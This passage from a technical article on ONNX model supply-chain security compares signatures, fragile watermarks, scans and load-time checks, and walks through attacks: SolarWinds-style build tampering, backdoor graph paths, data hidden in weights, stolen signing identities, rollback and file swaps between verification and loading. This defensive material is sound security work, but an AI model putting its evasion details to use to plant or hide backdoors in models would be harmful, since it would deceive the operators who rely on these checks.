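Taking 276 of these steps changes a weight of 0.01 to about −0.00998, which reverses its sign and should leave the hidden message readable. The attacker needs to know the unit size but can estimate it from the weights. This argument is based on the formulas, and the attack has not been tested. A file signature has no comparable gap.

The mark is also blind to most of an ONNX file:

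| Change | Signature over all files | DeepiSign-G |
|---|---|---|
| malicious retraining | detected | detected in the tests |
| one weight, chosen to preserve the mark | detected | probably missed |
| added nodes, original weights unchanged | detected | missed |
| changed metadata | detected | missed |
| same model saved with different bytes | breaks the signature | mark survives |

A backdoor path may need its own constants. A verifier that collects every initializer might notice them, but an attacker can store them in node attributes instead. The watermark's one advantage over a signature is that it survives re-saving, which doesn't change the model's weights (last row), but quantisation destroys both.

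*DeepiSign* argues for a watermark because a separate signature can get lost or need secure storage. But a lost signature does no harm if the verifier refuses unsigned models, and the watermark needs secure storage too, because every verifier has to keep the watermark's key secret.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) gives a better reason to use such marks, which is that some verifiers don't have the model file and so can't hash it. A customer of an online service, for example, can only send inputs and look at the answers. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) tested a mark for this case. The owner trains the model to draw a green block when the input contains a secret trigger. The block's correlation with the expected one was above 0.95 before the attacks and below 0.95 afterwards for every marked model. This suggests that the mark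 can reveal changes to the weights, but a path added to the graph with a different trigger could leave the green block intact.

Newer methods address other weaknesses of the early ones. Lyu, Qin and colleagues object in *Secure Difference Contraction Watermarking for Static Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that ordinary watermarks permanently alter the model, and they propose one that the owner can remove. *GHCW* stores a compressed copy of the most important information in the model, so that the owner can repair damaged weights without retraining. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and computes a separate code from their statistics, which helps locate changes. A publisher who can distribute files can get the same results more simply, with a signed list of array digests to show which array changed and a backup copy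 to restore it exactly.

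## What can still go wrong when the signature is valid?

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key or login signed these exact bytes. Sigstore's *Threat Model* notes that this doesn't guarantee that the right person was logged in, that they should have signed this file, or that the file is "good". An attacker can still alter a model before the publisher signs it, steal the publisher's key or login, supply an old signed version, or replace a file after its signature is checked.

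### The publisher signs a model that is already harmful

The best-known case involves ordinary software, the SolarWinds program Orion, which companies use to monitor their networks. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), several Orion updates containing a backdoor received SolarWinds' valid signature between March and May 2020, and customers could download them from the company's website. FireEye disclosed the attack in December. The victims included governments and technology companies on several continents.

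The attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the malware they had put on a SolarWinds build server:

1. Every second, it looked for a running build of Orion.
2. When it found one, it replaced a source file with a version containing the backdoor.
3. The server compiled the altered file as part of the normal build.
4. After the build, the malware restored the original file.

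The malware also compared the source file's hash with an expected value before replacing it, because a failed build might have led the developers to investigate. A developer who read the source file after the build would have seen nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* concludes that the attackers probably inserted the code before the final build stages, which include signing.

The same attack would work on an ONNX export. Malware on the bank's build server could wait for the export script to finish, change the first number in B2 to 5 and let the release process sign the result. A build attestation might not reveal this, because it would list the correct checkpoint and script.

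Building the model a second time on a separate machine can expose the change. SLSA (2026) recommends independent rebuilds because malware on one build system doesn't spread to the other. As with a repeated quantisation, the digests match only if the process is deterministic; otherwise the bank has to compare the nodes and weights. A rebuild from the same checkpoint won't detect a backdoor already in it, and repeating the training is expensive and often doesn't give identical weights.

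### What a scan adds

Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, describes scanning and signing as complementary because a scan looks for signs of malicious logic in the model, and a signature shows that the deployed model is the one that was scanned. The bank should therefore scan the model before signing it and record the digest of the scanned files. It can scan the same files again when the scanner's rules improve.

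Scanning would probably not have helped SolarWinds customers much. Huntress' *Supply Chain Exploitation of SolarWinds Orion Software* reports that only one of 67 antivirus engines flagged the backdoored file shortly after the disclosure. Scanners are better at finding known attacks than new ones. Pearcy uses SolarWinds to argue for scanning, since customers trusted the signature and nobody had verified the content. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, published Pearcy's article.

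A scanner can check ONNX graphs for suspicious structures. JFrog lists hidden layers that activate under certain conditions, connections that bypass important calculations, and branches that run only for particular inputs. A scanner can also flag operators from unknown sources and weight paths that lead outside the model's folder. But it can't tell that B2 should start with 0.01 rather than 5, because both are ordinary weight values. It also can't reliably distinguish malicious branches from harmless ones, which is why models from well-known publishers sometimes trigger warnings.

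JFrog gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for this kind of backdoor, and neither does Pearcy. It is unclear whether anyone has measured these rates independently for commercial ONNX scanners. Without them, a user can't tell how much a warning or a clean result means. Suppose that 100 out of a million models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

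- correct warnings: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- false warnings: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the warnings would be correct, and the scanner would still miss ten backdoors. So a warning is a reason to ask the publisher for an explanation, and a clean result doesn't mean the model is safe.

### Data hidden in the weights

A model can also carry data unrelated to its task. ONNXStego is a small Python program for hiding short messages in the 32-bit weights of an ONNX model. Its developers describe it as a proof of concept on GitHub's *modelsecurity* topic page, which dates its latest update to June 24, 2026.

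A model with a valid signature can still contain a message hidden in its weights. If the publisher's own employee or build system adds the message before signing, the digest covers the altered weights and the signature check passes. The check does detect a message added after signing, because hiding data changes the file's digest, even though the model can work much as before.

| When the message enters the weights | Check against the publisher's signed digest |
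|---|---|
| before signing | passes |
| after signing | fails |

ONNXStego also uses authenticated encryption, but this protects the hidden message, not the model. An attacker could change a weight that holds no part of the message, and the message would still decrypt correctly.

Hidden data doesn't run by itself, because ONNX Runtime treats it as part of the weights. But another program could extract it, or an employee could use a published model to smuggle out secrets. *Model X-Ray* (2024) discusses quantisation, random changes to bits and fine-tuning as ways to destroy such data. All three change the model, so it needs new tests and a new signature. Some hiding methods also add error-correcting codes that help the data survive fine-tuning. *Model X-Ray* therefore proposes detecting hidden data, but a short message may be hard to find in a large model because it changes so few weights.

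### Someone steals the key or the build account

A thief who copies the bank's private key can sign any model in the bank's name. Sigstore has no lasting key to steal, but a thief who takes over a login account used for signing can do the same. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication for every such account. It can't check this through the login protocol, so publishers have to enforce it themselves.

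Attackers can also take over an automated build. In May 2026 they published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages. SLSA describes three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the trusted repository's permissions.
2. The code planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later used.
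3. During the release, the planted code read the workflow's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The packages had genuine attestations with the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted them. If the bank exports and signs its models in a similar workflow, an attacker could produce an altered model signed with the bank's expected identity.

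SLSA Build Level 3 addresses this attack by requiring the platform to prevent builds from changing each other's caches or accessing its signing secrets. The TanStack packages came from a Level 2 process, which doesn't require this isolation. The onnx package's attestations are also at Level 2, which alone doesn't rule out a similar attack. Even Level 3 doesn't prevent someone from adding malicious code to the source.

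*DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring several identity checks before anyone can sign, so that compromising one login provider isn't enough to sign as someone else. The paper presents a working version for Sigstore, but publishers and verifiers both have to support the added checks.

### Revoking a stolen identity

After a thief steals the private key, the bank has to stop its servers from accepting the thief's signatures. With a plain key pair, it removes the old public key from every server and distributes a new one. This also blocks the good models signed with the old key, so the bank has to check and re-sign them. It can't keep accepting models dated before the theft, because a plain signature contains no trustworthy date and the thief can write any date into a file.

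Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, so the bank changes its policy instead of revoking a certificate. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* describes the response for software images, which also works for models:

1. Remove the stolen identity from the list of accepted signers.
2. Replace any software that may be malicious with known good copies.
3. Search the public log for everything the account signed.
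4. Put the digests of the malicious files on a blocklist.

The blocklist matters because the thief's old signatures will pass the identity check if the owner recovers the account and the bank starts accepting that identity again. The bank could also use the log's timestamps to keep accepting signatures made before the theft, but only if it knows when the theft happened.

The transparency log helps only if someone watches it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes rekor-monitor, a program that alerts publishers when someone uses their identity and that the company has been preparing for production use. A bank that releases one model a month would recognise an unexpected entry, but a publisher with hundreds of automated releases a day could much more easily miss a malicious one.

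A publisher who sets up the monitor should also test it by signing a harmless model and confirming that an alert arrives. Sigstore's threat model describes a version of the monitor that can search for identities in only one type of log entry, the default for Sigstore's general signing tool. OMS puts its statement in a DSSE envelope, which the log may store as another type, so this version could miss it.

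Other signals can reveal an attack sooner. Both TanStack build runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services may also go unnoticed if nobody outside monitors the logs. Attackers who took over Sigstore's certificate authority could obtain certificates for any identity. Publishers who sign with plain keys don't depend on these services, but if a key is stolen, no public log records what the thief signs.

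### An old version, another model or no signature

An attacker in the distribution channel may only need to substitute another model that the publisher signed, without altering any file. Suppose version 3 of the bank's payment model misses a certain kind of fraud, and version 4 fixes this. If the attacker replaces version 4 with version 3 and its original model.sig, every digest and signature is still valid. The attacker could also supply a different model from the same publisher, such as one for small payments that has the same inputs and outputs.

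To prevent both, the bank's servers need to know which model to expect. A policy entry could look like this, in an invented format:

```json
{
  "name": "payment-filter",
  "version": 4,
  "root_digest": "<64 digits>",
  "identity": "<the bank's release workflow>",
  "identity_provider": "<login provider>",
  "unsigned": "reject"
}
```

The name has to come from the signed statement or another signed file, because an attacker can rename a folder. Requiring a specific digest is the strictest rule, since it allows only one version of one model. Once the bank has set that digest, the signature adds little on the server. The signature is most useful earlier, when the bank decides whether to approve a new release and enter its digest.

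Microsoft's *Model catalog source* describes a similar list for Windows ML, Microsoft's system for running models on Windows. Each file's entry must have a SHA-256 digest. As with the ONNX Hub's manifest, the digests don't protect against an attacker who can edit the list, and restoring an old copy of the list could bring back an old model.

A fixed digest is inconvenient for thousands of phones that update automatically. Each phone can instead store the highest version number it has accepted and reject anything lower. The publisher has to put the version number in a signed file and, to return to older weights in an emergency, release them under a new, higher number. This rule doesn't help a new phone that has never accepted version 4, or one that an attacker keeps from receiving updates. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, deals with blocked updates through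 signed lists that expire. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own keys.

The attacker may also delete model.sig, in which case the program must refuse to load the model. CoSAI recommends that model repositories reject uploads with invalid or incomplete signatures. This keeps such files out of an honest repository, but users must still verify signatures on their own in case an attacker controls the repository.

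### Someone replaces a file between the check and the load

The bank's program first verifies the folder and then asks ONNX Runtime to open it. These are two separate readings of the files:

1. The signing tool reads weights.bin and finds the correct digest.
2. An attacker replaces weights.bin.
3. ONNX Runtime reads the new weights.bin.

An attacker can change a model after its signature is verified but before it is loaded. This requires write access to the folder during that interval, but not administrator rights on the server. If the folder is on a shared network drive, the attacker can make the change from another computer. CoSAI recommends verifying a model again just before loading it into memory, which shortens the interval but doesn't eliminate it.

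The bank can copy the model to a folder that only its deployment service can write to, verify it there and let the server read it from that folder. This requires no changes to ONNX Runtime and works for models of any size. The bank has to copy the model before verifying it, because otherwise an attacker could change a file during copying. On Linux, fs-verity can also make a file read-only and check each part against a hash tree when a program reads it. An administrator can still replace the file or switch off the protection.

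A program can read each file once, check those bytes and pass the same bytes to ONNX Runtime. The header *onnxruntime_c_api.h* defines one function that opens a model by path and another, CreateSessionFromArray, that loads it from memory. Loading from memory is safer here. A comment in the header does not make clear whether a session opened by path keeps reading the model file after it has started.

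External weights need a separate call. Bernard, in *python(api): add SessionOptions.add_external_initializers_from_files_in_memory*, describes a Python function that supplies whole weight files from memory. The bank can use it like this:

```python
import hashlib
import onnxruntime as ort

approved = {"model.onnx": "<64 digits>", "weights.bin": "<64 digits>"}
data = {}
for name, digest in approved.items():
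    with open("bank-model/" + name, "rb") as f:
        data[name] = f.read()
    if hashlib.sha256(data[name]).hexdigest() != digest:
        raise ValueError("wrong digest: " + name)

weights = data["weights.bin"]
options = ort.SessionOptions()
options.add_external_initializers_from_files_in_memory(
    ["weights.bin"], [weights], [len(weights)])
session = ort.InferenceSession(data["model.onnx"], sess_options=options)
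```

The approved digests must come from the bank's own configuration or from a manifest whose signature the program has verified. The program must also supply every weight file that model.onnx refers to. For programs in C, ONNX Runtime's *OrtApi Struct Reference* lists AddExternalInitializers, which replaces individual external arrays with data from the program.

Loading only model.onnx from memory leaves the gap open for the weights. ONNX Runtime's *Enable user loading model with external data from memory buffer* added a setting for the weights folder when the model is loaded from memory. ONNX Runtime's *Honor model_external_initializers_file_folder_path for file-path model loads* later extended the setting to models opened by path, where it overrides the model's own folder. A program could therefore verify bank-model and then load weights from somewhere else, so the check has to cover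 the folder specified in the setting.

The drawback of this method is that a 14 GB weights file has to fit into memory in full, possibly alongside ONNX Runtime's own copy. The limits are lower in a web browser. ONNX Runtime's *Working with Large Models* gives about 2 GB for a single data buffer in Chrome and 4 GB for WebAssembly, where the browser version runs.

A loader could hash each array just before using it, which would avoid holding a second copy of the whole file. ONNX Runtime has no documented option for this, but it does let developers replace part of the loading code. ONNX Runtime's *Introduce custom external data loader* allows an execution provider, the component that runs a model on a particular kind of hardware, to load external weights in its own way. Its purpose was to send weights straight to the GPU, but a developer could add a digest check there. That check would cover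 only the external weights, so the program would still have to check model.onnx separately.

A loader that checks the signature must hash the same bytes that it passes on. ONNX Runtime's *API to get external initializer info + lazy load external OrtValues* describes an interface that maps weight files into memory and loads arrays only on demand. The gap between checking and loading can therefore continue after the program opens the model. If an attacker overwrites a mapped file in place during that gap, the new bytes may reach the model even though the loader has already checked the whole file.

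### Caches and compiled copies

A server may run a file that the publisher never signed. ONNX Runtime can save an optimised version of a model, and its TensorRT and MIGraphX options (for NVIDIA and AMD chips) can save compiled versions and load them at the next start. ONNX Runtime does not save these files by default. If the bank turns on the TensorRT cache, an attacker who can write to the cache folder may be able to change the model that the server runs without changing model.onnx or its signature.

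The bank can protect the cache folder the same way as the model folder, delete the cache and recompile at each start, or sign the compiled files and check them before use. Recompiling is the simplest option but slows each start. TensorRT can also be configured to decrypt cached engines with a separate library. If the bank uses this option, it has to protect that library too, since an attacker who replaces it controls what the server loads.

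In 2026, ONNX Runtime introduced model packages, which put several versions of a model in one folder. According to ONNX Runtime's *Model Package Support*, the loader picks the compiled version that suits the hardware. A signature over only the original model.onnx would not cover that version, so the publisher has to sign the whole package.

ONNX Runtime's *Expand model package with authoring tools and schema versioning* describes a package format that refers to shared files by SHA-256 digest, and a function, ModelPackage_Validate, that hashes the files again. The description doesn't state that loading a model calls this function, so a program should call it explicitly. Even then, an attacker could change a file between the check and the load, which read-only storage prevents. An attacker who can edit the package's file list can also enter new digests, and a signature over the package protects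 against this.

### Which check helps against which attacker?

In the table, a load-time check means comparing the exact bytes in use with a digest the bank approved earlier. The table covers the case where the bank checks signatures and attestations against the right key or identity when the model arrives.

| Attacker's position | Failure | Signature | Build attestation | Scan | Load-time check |
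|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher or build system | harmful change before signing | no | sometimes, if it shows a wrong input | sometimes | no |
| Publisher or build system | data hidden before signing | no | sometimes, if it shows a wrong input | sometimes | no |
| Publisher or build system | stolen key or account | only after revocation | only if the thief can't produce one too | sometimes | yes, if the bank approved the real model first |
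| Distribution channel | changed model or data hidden after signing | yes | yes, because the digest differs | sometimes | yes |
| Distribution channel | old version or another signed model | only with a rule for name and version | only with a rule for the source version | rarely | yes |
| Distribution channel | missing signature | yes, if the program rejects unsigned models | only if the program requires one | no | yes |
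| Running machine, no administrator rights | file replaced after the check | no | no | no | yes |
| Running machine, no administrator rights | changed cache or compiled copy | no | no | no | only if it covers that copy |
| Running machine, administrator rights | changed model, checks or memory | no | no | no | no, without protected hardware |
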